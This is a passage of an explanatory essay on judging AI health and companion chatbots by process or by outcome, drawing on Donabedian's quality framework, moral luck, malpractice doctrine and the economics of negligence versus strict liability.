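# Process standards versus outcome standards for judging AI conduct in care roles

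## What it means to judge care by process or by outcome

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now give medical advice, help doctors make decisions and talk with people in distress. These are care roles, in which someone relies on an agent for their health or welfare, as people rely on a clinician, therapist, triage adviser or companion. The two basic standards for judging conduct in these roles are process and outcome. A process standard is based on whether the conduct was defensible given what anyone could have known at the time. An outcome standard is based on what happened to the person, regardless of the quality of the conduct.

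Process and outcome standards give different judgments in the following invented case. Ana and Ben write to the same AI assistant on the same evening. Both are thirty-five and healthy, and have had a fever, a sore throat and aching muscles for two days. The assistant asks each of them about chest pain, breathlessness, a stiff neck, a rash and confusion, and neither has any of these. It tells both to rest, drink plenty and take paracetamol, and to call a doctor if a warning sign appears or the fever lasts another three days. Ana is back at work on Monday, but Ben dies two nights later from a rare complication in which the virus inflamed his heart muscle.

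A careful doctor with the same facts would have told Ben the same thing, so both replies pass a process standard. Only the reply to Ana passes an outcome standard, even though the two replies are identical. Suppose a man writes that he has crushing chest pain, and the assistant tells him it is indigestion without asking any questions. If it is indigestion, he recovers and the reply passes an outcome standard. If it is a heart attack and he dies, the reply fails both standards.

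| Conduct | Result | Process standard | Outcome standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | Recovery | Pass | Pass |
| Sound advice | Death | Pass | Fail |
| Careless advice | Recovery | Fail | Pass |
| Careless advice | Death | Fail | Fail |

The choice of standard matters only in the two middle rows, unlucky care and lucky carelessness. More cases fall in those rows when results depend less on conduct, as often happens in everyday medicine. Most sore throats get better whatever the advice, so an outcome standard would miss most careless replies about them. A process standard, on the other hand, passes harmful advice for as long as everyone believes the advice is sound.

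### Structure, process and outcome

Hospital reviewers faced this problem long before software gave advice. In 1966 the physician Avedis Donabedian surveyed their methods in *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (reprinted in the *Milbank Quarterly* in 2005) and grouped them by whether they assessed structure, process or outcome. Structure is the setting, including equipment, staff qualifications and organisation. Process is what clinicians do, from taking the history to justifying the treatment. Outcome is recovery, restored function or survival.

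Donabedian called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of care. Few people dispute that survival is good, and deaths are easy to count. But he listed several reasons for caution. Outcomes reflect both how much medicine can achieve and how well the doctor applied it. Many things besides care affect them, and some outcomes take decades to appear. People can also disagree about which result is right. Surgeons regarded fixing a dislocated hip in one position as good medicine, yet it could cripple a Navajo patient who spent much of the day sitting on the floor or in the saddle. And a hospital can see from bad outcomes that something is wrong, but it can't identify the cause from the outcomes alone.

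*Whatever can go wrong, need not go wrong*, a later paper on quality in epidemiology, defines outcomes in the Donabedian model as changes "that can be attributed to health care". Ben would have died even if he had never written to the assistant. By that definition, his death may not be an outcome of the advice, unless better advice would have saved him.

Judging process avoids some of this, since it directly examines whether the clinician practised medicine properly, but someone has to define proper practice. Donabedian found two sources for the criteria. Empirical standards come from what other practitioners actually do, so they are attainable, but a whole profession can meet them while giving mediocre care. Normative standards come from textbooks and expert panels, and they can diverge from actual practice. Peterson and Barsamian, two researchers whose work he reviewed, began with a rule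 that surgeons should have the husband's semen examined before operating on a woman for Stein-Leventhal syndrome (now polycystic ovary syndrome). They found no case in which a surgeon had done so, and dropped the rule.

Turning criteria into a score raises further problems. Peterson and colleagues scored general practitioners out of 107, with up to 30 points for the history, 34 for the physical examination and only 9 for therapy. They chose these weights because treatments change while good history-taking hardly does, but Donabedian regarded all such weights as arbitrary. He also pointed out that one vital error can make care disastrous as a whole even when most of its parts are good. Expert judges also sometimes disagree. Morehead and colleagues had two judges rate hospital care for the families of Teamsters union members as optimal or less than optimal. The judges agreed in 78 per cent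 of cases at first, and in 92 per cent after reviewing their disagreements.

Process measures depend on evidence about outcomes. Prescribing penicillin for certain pneumonias counts as good process only because studies showed that patients recover with it. Donabedian gave conformity to accepted practice a "conditional or interim validity", which lasts as long as the evidence supports the practice.

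### Moral luck

Whether it is fair to hold Ben's death against anyone is a case of an older problem that philosophers call moral luck. Bernard Williams introduced the phrase, and he and Thomas Nagel set out the problem in a pair of articles in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), revised in 2025, describes a conflict between the Control Principle and the way people usually judge each other. The principle holds that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on things under their control. Yet people constantly judge others for how things turned out. For example, they blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose intended victim happened to trip as the bullet arrived.

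Nagel called luck in how things turn out resultant luck, and people's intuitions about it are uneven. If two drivers take every precaution and one of them kills a dog that runs into the road, few people blame that driver more than the other. If two drivers forget to have their brakes checked, the brakes fail, and only one of them has a child in the road ahead, many people blame that driver more, although neither controlled where the child was. Ana and Ben are like the careful drivers, while the two versions of the chest pain case are like the careless ones. An outcome standard therefore looks most unfair when the conduct was sound, and much less unfair when it was careless. American tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, also treats a negligent person who causes harm differently from one who happens not to.

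One reply to the problem is that a bad result matters only as evidence of how careful someone was. We rarely know that exactly, so we infer it, fallibly, from what happened. This explains a good deal about human care, where the notes may be incomplete and the doctor's memory self-serving. It applies less to a chatbot whose transcripts are kept. Ana's and Ben's conversations are the same, and the text already shows everything we could learn from Ben's death about how the assistant treated him. His death could reveal a weakness in the advice itself, but a single death is very poor evidence of that.

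Another reply separates blame from repair. Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We would think it strange if the driver felt only what a bystander feels. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret, which can include a wish to compensate the family. The philosopher Susan Wolf goes further and considers it a virtue to take responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even blameless ones. If they are right, a company could owe Ben's family something without having done anything wrong. That matters for AI because we could decide who should pay without first settling whether a language model can be blamed.

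### One result or a rate over many cases

People arguing about process and outcome often conflate the result of one case with an outcome rate, which is how often harm or benefit follows across many cases. The objection that outcomes depend on luck is strong against judging by a single result and much weaker against judging by a rate.

Suppose that ten in every million people with Ana's and Ben's symptoms will die of heart inflammation if they get the advice above. A doctor who sees a thousand such patients a year for forty years sees 40,000 and should expect 0.4 deaths. The chance of seeing no deaths is about two in three, so whether the doctor's record shows none or one is almost pure luck. An assistant that answers ten million such messages should expect 100 deaths. If a new version also asks people to count their pulse, and this halves the risk, the next ten million messages should lead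 to about 50 deaths. Chance alone would typically move the gap between the two counts by about 12, so a gap of 50 is clear evidence that the new advice is better. With only one million messages for each version, the expected counts are 10 and 5, and that gap is too small for anyone to be confident that the new advice is better.

Real assistants work at this scale. In January 2026, OpenAI reported in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asked about healthcare each week. By July the company put the number at more than 300 million people a week, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI*. Some people ask these questions in place of a consultation. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults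 in June and found that 34 per cent used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15 per cent to help decide whether to see a doctor.

Scale also matters, because one doctor's bad habit affects that doctor's patients, while a fault in a widely used model can affect everyone who asks a similar question until someone corrects it. The developer cannot control whether Ben is the one who falls ill, but it can control the advice, and once it has counted the deaths it knows roughly how many to expect. Leaving the old wording in place is then a decision that a process standard can condemn. Over enough cases the two standards begin to converge, because the outcome rate becomes part of what the developer could have known.

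In practice, a developer sees messages but seldom learns whether a user died, and Ben's conversation ends without showing what happened to him. ChatGPT's health feature lets some users connect their medical records, as EMARKETER describes, which might in time supply some of the missing information. Users' judgments are a poor substitute. Only 5 per cent of those who use chatbots for health told Kikuchi and colleagues that the information was not too helpful or not at all helpful, but Ben would probably also have called his advice helpful on the evening he got it.

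Comparing outcome rates fairly also requires similar groups of people. In the same survey, 44 per cent of adults under 30 used chatbots for health, compared with 17 per cent of those aged 65 and over. A chatbot's users may therefore have a lower death rate than a clinic's patients just because they are younger. Larger samples do not remove such differences, so the strongest comparisons randomly assign people to one kind of care or another.

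### Whose conduct is in question

Ben's family could complain about any of the model's reply, the developer that trained and released the model, the clinic that deployed it (if he reached the assistant through one), and the clinician who was supposed to supervise it. Either standard can apply to each, and one may meet it while another fails. For example, the reply may have been defensible even though the developer carelessly never tested the model on heart conditions. Or the developer may have tested the model thoroughly for adults, but the clinic then offered it to parents of newborns.

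Donabedian described a hospital pathologist who had reported uterine hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the lining of the womb, in 60 to 65 per cent of the samples from one type of operation, when the true figure was between 5 and 8 per cent. A surgeon who trusted those reports might have reasoned well from bad data and performed an operation the patient didn't need. Under a process standard, the surgeon would pass but the laboratory would fail. An AI assistant that gives sensible advice based on a false test result is in the same position as the surgeon.

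The public seems most inclined to trust the supervising clinician. Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that Americans are open to AI in tasks up to and including diagnosis, but largely do not want it to operate without human oversight. Many clinicians are already in a position to provide that oversight. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 81 per cent of the 1,692 physicians surveyed said they use AI in their practices, up from 38 per cent in 2023 (*AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*). The figure is self-reported and does not mean that four in five practices use AI to help diagnose patients. The legal scholar Claudia Haupt also noted in *Artificial Professional Advice* (2019) that supervision is useful only if the supervisor is qualified to do it, and that a medical licence does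 not show that a doctor can tell when a model is wrong.

People who use a chatbot as a therapist or companion often have no clinician involved, which leaves the chatbot's reply and the companies behind it to be judged. Yam (2026) reports in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them* that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who turn to them for social and mental health support than think they help.

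### Three models from human care

Human medicine offers three models for judging these parties. The standard of care is the level of care, skill and knowledge that malpractice law requires of a clinician. It is a process standard, based largely on what competent colleagues would have done. Guideline adherence is also a process standard, but it compares conduct with a practice guideline. This is a published recommendation, usually from a medical society or public body, on how to manage a condition. Accountability for results makes a person or organisation answer for what happened to patients, in one case or as a rate, whether or not anyone can identify a mistake.

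The case for starting with professional rules rests on the patient's reliance on the adviser. Haupt argues that advice is valuable because the professional knows things the patient does not, and that licensing, fiduciary duties, informed consent and malpractice liability all exist to make that reliance safe. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain relies on it in much the same way. But Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* (2026), point out that malpractice standards do not apply to algorithms, which hold no professional licence, and that no court has yet said what a reasonable AI system would do. They would apply the standard used for doctors, who may not prescribe heroin but may, and sometimes must, warn a patient who uses it about a dangerous interaction.

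## What malpractice law asks of a clinician

Malpractice law uses both process and outcome standards. Someone who sues a doctor for negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and harm: the doctor owed the patient a duty of care and breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and the breach caused an injury that the law compensates. Breach is a process test because it compares what the doctor did with what a competent doctor would have done with the same information. The harm requirement is an outcome test, so a claim fails if the patient wasn't harmed, however bad the care was.

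Doctors and their patients rarely dispute whether the doctor owed a duty of care. That duty begins when the doctor takes on the patient's care, and American courts have sometimes found that making an appointment was enough. Judges therefore often list only the other elements of a malpractice claim. In *Pearson v. MedStar Washington Hospital Center* (2026), the D.C. Court of Appeals listed the standard of care, a deviation from it, and a causal link between the deviation and the injury.

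If a human doctor had advised Ben and the man with chest pain, Ben's family could not prove breach, since a careful doctor would have told him the same thing. The man with chest pain could not prove harm, since he really did have indigestion. If he had instead died of a heart attack, his family could prove breach and harm, but they would still lose if the attack would have killed him even with an ambulance at the door. A doctor who skips the same questions with a hundred patients and injures one owes damages only to that patient.

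### Custom as the benchmark

For most of the twentieth century, American courts compared a doctor's conduct with what doctors usually did to decide whether the doctor had breached the duty of care. In other trades, following custom was evidence of care but didn't settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

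Philip Peters, in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (2024), gives the two usual reasons for treating doctors differently. Lay jurors are poorly qualified to condemn a treatment that most doctors use, and courts have trusted doctors to put patients ahead of profit when they decide how to practise. Some courts have deferred heavily to custom. In 2017 the Wisconsin Supreme Court affirmed a decision under which customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective". Judging doctors by custom gives legal force to Donabedian's empirical standard, and it has the same weakness he saw in that standard.

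An English court set out a similar rule in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy for depression, without a muscle relaxant and with little restraint, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice accepted as proper by "a responsible body of medical men skilled in that particular art", even if other doctors would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital. The Bolam test protects minority practice as well as custom, since the doctor needs the support of only one responsible body of opinion. It also leaves the court little to decide once the defence has found respectable experts who support the doctor.

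The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, limited courts' deference to expert opinion in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a court may reject expert opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis, for instance because the experts have not properly weighed the risks against the benefits. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing trouble, and a senior doctor failed to come when a nurse called her. His breathing failed, his heart stopped and he suffered severe brain damage. The health authority admitted that the doctor should have come, but only a breathing tube would have saved him, and she said she would not have inserted one. The experts disagreed about whether withholding the tube would have been competent. Lord Browne-Wilkinson expected that courts would rarely have grounds to reject expert opinion and did not think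 they did here, so the family lost.

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held two ophthalmologists negligent even though they had followed their profession's usual practice. Barbara Helling had seen them for years about short sight and her contact lenses. They first tested her eye pressure in 1968, when she was 32, and found glaucoma. By then her field of vision was about five degrees high and ten degrees wide. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test people under forty, because glaucoma affects only about one in 25,000 of them, and a jury found for the doctors. The Supreme Court reversed, ruling that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law because the test was cheap and harmless and could prevent permanent damage. It sent the case back only to decide the amount of damages.

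At that rate, doctors would have to test about 25,000 people under forty to find one case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of the tests and the number of false alarms. A court looking at one woman who has lost most of her sight is badly placed to weigh those factors.

In a concurring opinion, Justice Utter agreed with the result in *Helling v. Carey* but disliked placing "a stigma of moral blame" on doctors who had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He thought the decision came close to strict liability, which is liability for harm without proof of carelessness, and he was willing to impose that openly. Like the philosophers who separate blame from repair, he could hold the doctors liable without concluding that they had done wrong.

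### From custom to competence

The American Law Institute (ALI) is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It publishes Restatements, which summarise the common law and often influence courts but do not bind them. In May 2024 its members approved the first Restatement devoted to medical malpractice. Section 5 requires a doctor to give care that is "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" working in comparable conditions.

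Section 5 requires a doctor to provide care that the profession considers acceptable, which can differ from the care doctors customarily provide. If most doctors in busy clinics skip a check that nearly all of them would call necessary, a doctor who skips it meets the customary standard but breaches section 5. Doctors still set the standard, and a jury is not allowed to replace it with its own idea of good medicine.

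Peters, who advised the drafters, argues that much of American law had already moved this way. By 2000, twelve jurisdictions had expressly rejected reliance on custom and nine more had endorsed a "reasonable physician" test. Together they made up roughly forty per cent of the states. Trial judges elsewhere often let experts testify that care was or wasn't "acceptable", without asking what most doctors do. Few experts could answer that question, because they do not know what fraction of their colleagues would have acted as the defendant did.

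Model jury instructions, the standard wording that judges read to jurors, seem to have changed even more. Peters cites a memorandum by the lawyer Larry Stewart, who found "reasonably prudent physician" wording, or something close to it, in a majority of states. *A Bridge Too Far* (Stewart and Peck, 2025) reports such wording in every American jurisdiction. That count probably overstates the change, since the same sentence can refer to both customary practice and reasonable prudence. In 2018, for example, the Nebraska Supreme Court based the standard of care on "the customary practices prevailing among reasonable and prudent physicians". Peters says that confusing and conflicting language makes a precise count virtually impossible.

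He objects that custom protects doctors who keep using an obsolete treatment and leaves those who adopt a better one early open to liability. Oncologists were once so sure of radical mastectomy that they held up clinical trials for decades, and thousands of women had a mutilating operation that turned out to be worthless. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict control of blood sugar reduces diabetes complications, only one in four patients was getting the recommended number of annual tests, so a doctor who neglected them could have cited custom in his defense.

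Peters also doubts that doctors' motives justify the trust traditionally placed in the profession. Doctors who own a laboratory or an X-ray facility, for example, order its services far more often than doctors who don't.

The drafters kept a role for custom. Early comments to the section came close to presuming that customary care was competent, and plaintiffs' lawyers objected. The compromise describes prevailing practice as usually competent, but the deciding test is what other professionals regard as competent. Aaron, Robertson, King and colleagues (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expect states to adopt the Restatement at different times and to different degrees, and warn doctors that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice. According to Hunter (2026), in *Supreme Court Cites Torts 3d*, both the majority and the dissent in the US Supreme Court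 case *Chiles v. Salazar* cited the Restatement. That case concerned free speech and a Colorado law on conversion therapy, so it did not decide what counts as competent care.

It is hard to say who the "similar medical providers" would be for a chatbot. If a court compared it only with other chatbots, the benchmark would be the custom of a young industry, and all of the industry's products could fall short. Comparing it with doctors would avoid that problem, but a chatbot usually can't examine the patient as a doctor can.

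### Guidelines as shield and sword

Under section 6 of the Restatement, a patient normally needs a qualified expert to prove breach. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) lists the exceptions: the doctor admits the breach, the breach is a matter of common knowledge, or the injury itself suggests negligence.

Under section 6(b), a doctor may use compliance with a relevant and authoritative practice guideline to rebut the patient's claim. Compliance may also be enough for a jury to find that the doctor met an acceptable standard, even without a defence expert on the standard of care. A patient who shows that the doctor departed from a guideline gets no matching benefit and still needs an expert.

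Mark Hall's *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (2026) explains the rule with a breast cancer example. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel created by the federal health department, recommends that women at ordinary risk have a mammogram every two years. A doctor tells a low-risk patient that she does not need one every year, and 20 months after her last scan she learns she has stage 3 cancer. She sues, with an expert who says annual scans are better. The doctor can get the case to a jury by showing compliance with the Task Force's advice. If the patient had no expert and relied only on the American Cancer Society's recommendation of annual scans, her claim would fail before it reached a jury.

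Stewart and Peck, prominent plaintiffs' lawyers who took part in the ALI project, want courts to reject section 6(b). They object first to the quality of guidelines, citing an estimate of nearly 3,000 guidelines from more than 350 bodies, with many in conflict. Some guidelines also serve their authors' interests. In *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America* (2014), a federal appeals court found that two pathology societies had written guidelines partly to limit their own members' liability in court. In 2008 Connecticut's attorney general announced that an investigation had found flaws in how the Infectious Diseases Society of America produced its guidelines on Lyme disease.

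They also object that a guideline is hearsay, a statement made outside court by someone the other side cannot cross-examine. Courts usually admit such texts only in support of an expert's testimony. They argue that Section 6(b) would let only one side use this hearsay as proof in place of an expert. They call it a "safe harbor" for doctors and say no court has ever held that a guideline's use depends on which party offers it.

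Hall was one of the Restatement's three Reporters, as the ALI calls its drafters, so he is defending his own work. He replies that section 6(b) does not change the rules of evidence. A judge must still find a ground for admitting the guideline, and the patient's experts can still attack it. On quality, he argues that the alternative to a guideline is an expert chosen and paid by one side, who may have little to rely on except personal experience. He also disputes Stewart and Peck's claim that doctors consider up to half of guidelines untrustworthy. The figure comes from an article by orthopaedic surgeons in Barcelona and reflects researchers' judgment rather than a survey of practising doctors.

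He argues that the asymmetry follows logically from what the patient has to prove. To prove breach, the patient must show that the doctor's conduct met no acceptable standard. Complying with one acceptable standard defeats that claim, but a doctor who departs from one standard may still have followed another. Courts treat drug labels similarly. Prescribing as the label directs is initial proof of proper care, but prescribing off-label is not enough to prove negligence, because doctors often have good reasons for it.

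The logic works well for mammograms, where respectable bodies disagree, but less well for a guideline that sets a minimum everyone accepts, such as asking about allergies before giving penicillin. Departing from such a guideline is strong evidence of carelessness, yet under section 6(b) the patient can't rely on it unless an expert or common knowledge supplies the missing proof. Hall's reply on quality also depends on judges being able to recognise an authoritative guideline. The pathology guidelines in *Adams* were unusually open about their purpose, and Stewart and Peck doubt that future ones will be.

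The dispute matters less in practice than its intensity suggests. According to the Restatement's comments, someone will usually have to testify about how the guideline applies and whether the doctor followed it. The jury can also still find against a doctor who followed it, so section 6(b) is not strictly a safe harbour, which is a rule that shields a defendant who can show compliance with a stated process. Maine tried something much closer to one in the 1990s, with a law that gave doctors a defence for following official guidelines and barred patients from using the same guidelines against them. The state let the law lapse after about eight years, when its supporters concluded that no doctor had used the defence in court. Researchers have since used Oregon claims files to estimate what a safe harbour would change, and Utah's law on mental health chatbots now includes a defence based on stated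 safeguards.

### When the injury is evidence of negligence

Outcomes can also help to prove breach. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer negligence from the injury alone. LSU Law gives the example of a young patient in intensive care, recovering from an abdominal infection, who has a dislocated shoulder after a technician takes an X-ray. Taking an X-ray does not dislocate a shoulder, so the jury can infer that someone probably mishandled the patient, even without knowing exactly what the technician did.

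The patient must show that such an injury ordinarily does not happen without negligence, that the defendant had exclusive control over its cause, and that the patient did not contribute to it. In *Pearson*, the D.C. Court of Appeals explained why judges apply this test cautiously in medicine. Complications sometimes follow good treatment, so a bad result alone is not enough to infer negligence. Negligence must be more likely than any other explanation the evidence supports.

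Barry Pearson went into hospital with chest pains in September 2019 and died there three months later with a pressure ulcer 15 centimetres long and more than 2 centimetres deep. His widow first alleged failures of process, including poor wound care and not turning him often enough. She later dropped those claims and argued that the ulcer itself showed negligence. The hospital's expert explained how his other conditions, including kidney failure, heart failure, a stroke, repeated bleeding and low blood oxygen, kept the wound from healing. Her experts did not address those conditions, and she lost without a trial.

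A severe injury can be much more common after careless treatment and still be weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose an injury follows one in ten careless procedures and one in 1,000 careful ones, and 1 per cent of procedures are careless. Among 100,000 procedures, the 1,000 careless ones cause 100 injuries and the 99,000 careful ones cause 99. Carelessness makes the injury a hundred times more likely, yet an injured patient has only about an even chance of having been treated carelessly. The doctrine works for the dislocated shoulder because careful X-rays almost never cause that injury.

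### Paying for a lost chance

Causation creates a different problem when the patient was already very ill. A patient must ordinarily prove that proper care would more likely than not have avoided the injury. Kenneth Simons (2023), in *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome*, gives the example of a doctor who carelessly misses a cancer, raising the patient's risk of dying from 30 to 45 per cent. Of every 45 such patients who die, 30 would have died anyway, so if the patient dies, her family cannot show that the delay probably caused her death and gets nothing. The same would be true for every patient in her position, so a doctor could repeat this mistake without ever paying damages.

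Most courts that have considered whether a patient can recover for a lost chance of a better outcome now allow partial damages, though a significant minority refuse. The best-known case is *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), in which a late diagnosis cut the patient's chance of survival from 39 to 25 per cent. In *Smith v. Providence Health & Services* (2017), the Oregon Supreme Court held that state law allows such a claim. The plaintiff, whose stroke went undiagnosed, said he had missed a treatment that leads to a much better result 33 per cent of the time. Section 8 of the Restatement, in the 2023 draft that Simons discusses, treats a significant increase in the chance of serious injury or death as a harm in itself. The patient must still prove that the care was negligent.

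Courts almost always set the payment by subtraction, multiplying full damages by the rise in risk. If full damages are $1 million, the family in Simons's example gets 15 per cent, or $150,000. Simons argues that courts should use a ratio instead. By the time of the trial everyone knows that the patient died, so hers is one of the 45 deaths, and the chance that the delay killed her is 15 out of 45. Simons would therefore give her family a third, or about $333,000.

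A group of 100 such patients shows what is at stake. The delay causes 15 extra deaths, which is $15 million of harm.

| Rule | Paid for each death | Paid for all 45 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | $0 | $0 |
| Subtraction | $150,000 | $6.75 million |
| Ratio | $333,333 | $15 million |

The ratio makes the doctor pay for exactly the harm the delay caused. Subtraction would give the same $15 million only if all 100 patients could claim, including the 55 who survive. Most courts do not compensate people for a risk of harm that never happened, so Simons seems right that the usual method awards too little after a death. The ordinary rule can also make doctors pay too much. If carelessness raised the risk of death from 30 to 70 per cent, it would more likely than not have caused any given death. Among 100 patients, the families of all 70 who died could then recover in full, although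 carelessness caused only 40 of the deaths.

The choice matters even more when risks are tiny and patients are numerous. Suppose the developer of Ben's assistant knew that asking people to count their pulse would cut deaths from ten to five in a million, but carelessly left the advice unchanged. If a court applied the lost-chance doctrine to the developer, Ben's family would get $500,000 under the ratio method and $5 under subtraction. The ordinary rule would give them nothing, because the chance that the omission killed him is exactly one half. Simons accepts that courts might refuse claims where the risks are so low that the statistics are unreliable. An assistant's records might make the statistics reliable enough, but only if someone finds out which users died.

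### The stated test and the verdict

Judicial opinions, Restatements and jury instructions are good evidence of what judges say the test is, but much weaker evidence of who wins. No jury heard the *Pearson* case. In a trial that Daniel Merenstein described in 2004, the jury rejected several national guidelines that advised caution in using a blood test for prostate cancer. A rule like section 6(b) would have allowed, but not required, that jury to accept the guidelines. Jurors also know how the patient fared before they judge the care, and no legal definition of breach can guarantee that they will ignore this. Peters believes that juries generally favour doctors when in doubt, a claim that researchers have checked against claims files and experiments with mock jurors.

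## What economic and statistical theory predicts

Words such as "competent" and "reasonable" leave open how much care is enough. Judge Learned Hand proposed a test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore. Under this test, now called the Hand formula, a precaution is due when its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists compare the burden with the reduction in expected loss. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes this as x < (p − p′)h, where x is the cost of care, h is the harm, and p and p′ are the probabilities of harm without and with that care.

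The question about counting the pulse would cut deaths among people with Ben's symptoms from ten in a million to five. If a death counts as a $1 million loss, asking the question is worth $5 per conversation. Adding it costs the developer almost nothing, but it also burdens users. Suppose a minute spent counting is worth 50 cents, and one user in 500 gets a misleading count and makes a needless $1,000 trip to an emergency department. The trips add $2 per conversation, which brings the burden to $2.50, so a careful developer would include the question. If one user in 100 makes the trip, the burden rises to $10.50 and leaving the question out is reasonable, though it would not be if a death counted as a $10 million loss.

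The Hand formula is a process standard, but its P term, the probability of harm, is an outcome rate, so nobody can apply the formula well without some idea of how often users are harmed.

### Care and the amount of activity

Negligence and strict liability can both lead people to take the right amount of care. Under strict liability, someone who spends x on care also pays for any accident, so their expected cost is x + p(x)h, where p(x) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm it causes. This is also the total expected cost to society, so the level of care that minimizes their own cost also minimizes society's. Under negligence, people pay for harm only if they took less than due care, so if courts set due care at that same level, meeting it is again the cheapest choice.

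Strict liability gives people more reason than negligence does to limit how often they do something risky. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the example of a careful driver who still puts pedestrians at some risk. Under negligence, the driver pays nothing for accidents that due care would not have prevented, and so has no reason to consider them when deciding whether to drive. Under strict liability, the driver pays for them and drives only when the trip is worth the risk. Taxi fares would also rise under strict liability to cover accidents, so people would take fewer rides. Courts could in theory treat driving too much as negligent, but they would struggle to work out how much driving is right.

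Patients and users differ from pedestrians because they choose the service that may harm them. Shavell compares them to diners at a restaurant. Diners who know the risk of food poisoning add it to the price of a meal, so they eat out the right amount under either negligence or strict liability. Diners who underestimate the risk eat out too often under negligence, but not under strict liability, because the menu price then includes the expected cost of the harm.

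Suppose a companion chatbot costs $6 a month to run and, even with due care, causes each user an average of $5 of harm. Under negligence, a competitive price is $6. Someone who thinks the chatbot is harmless and would get $8 of value from it will sign up, although its total cost, including the harm, is $11. Under strict liability the price is $11, and that person does not sign up. Users seldom hear about people like Ben, so they are badly placed to judge the risk, which favours strict liability. Shavell adds that this works only for harm that money can compensate. People who underestimate their risk of dying will still take too much risk, however much their families would receive.

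Strict liability can also discourage useful care. It gives the right incentives only if people pay for the harm they cause. Shavell measures that harm against what would have happened if they had not engaged in the activity at all. Patients are often already ill, and much of the harm they suffer would have happened anyway. A hospital that had to pay for every death on its wards would have reason to turn away the sickest people, even if it offered them their best chance of survival.

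Shavell's basic model also assumes that the injurer receives the full benefit of the activity. If a free assistant sends a hundred people with heart attacks to hospital and wrongly tells one to stay at home, its developer collects nothing from the survivors but, under strict liability, would pay damages for the one error. The developer might stop the assistant from answering questions about chest pain altogether, even though its answers saved many more lives than they ended.

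American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that they should not require an activity to be uncommon. Under that requirement, strict liability would become less likely to apply to an AI assistant's advice as more people used the assistant and its total harm grew.

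### When the assumptions fail

The case for negligence assumes that courts can see how much care someone took and know how much was due. Under strict liability, they need only measure the harm and establish who caused it. If a precaution leaves no trace, courts cannot require it, and negligence gives nobody a reason to take it. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. A chatbot's transcript shows everything it told Ben, but not how the developer chose the training data or whether anyone read the safety test results.

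A doctor who takes exactly the care that is due may still be found liable if a court underestimates her care, so she has reason to do more than necessary. This helps explain defensive medicine, in which doctors order needless tests or refuse risky patients to avoid lawsuits. If courts set the standard of due care much too high, people may stop trying to meet it and accept that they will pay damages.

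Doctors can also protect themselves by following an AI adviser. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, modelled a doctor who receives a diagnosis from a system that gives no reasons. If she rejects a correct diagnosis, she bears the full loss. If she accepts a wrong one, she may share the loss with the manufacturer or escape it, partly because the system's agreement makes her look less careless.

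Suppose a doctor would bear a quarter of the loss, L, if she accepted a wrong diagnosis from the system, and all of it if she rejected a correct one. If she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the system is right, her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.25L, or 0.175L, if she accepts the diagnosis and 0.3L if she rejects it. She is therefore safer accepting a diagnosis that she believes is probably wrong, unless she puts the chance that it is right below 20 per cent. These shares of the loss are assumptions, and a court might well punish a doctor who ignored her own judgement. Wei and colleagues think explanations would help, because the doctor could check the system's reasoning as she would a colleague's.

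Neither liability rule works well if the injurer cannot pay for all the harm, which Shavell calls the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a start-up worth $20 million could spend $5 million to remove a 10 per cent chance of causing $500 million of harm. The fix would prevent $50 million of harm on average. But the company can lose only $20 million, so skipping the fix costs it $2 million on average, and it has no financial reason to spend $5 million. Insurance restores some of the incentive if the insurer can see how careful the company is and charge accordingly.

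For liability to encourage care, victims also have to sue. Shavell imagines a $100 harm that is certain to happen unless the injurer spends $1 on care, which cuts the chance to 1 per cent. If a lawsuit costs the victim $200, nobody sues, the injurer takes no care and every victim loses $100. If the injurer expected victims to sue anyway, it would spend the $1, and the average cost would fall to $4, including the occasional lawsuit. Minor harm from a chatbot's advice could easily follow this pattern. In other cases people sue too much because they ignore the costs they impose on the defendant and the courts. Shavell cites estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

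### Rewarding what someone can measure

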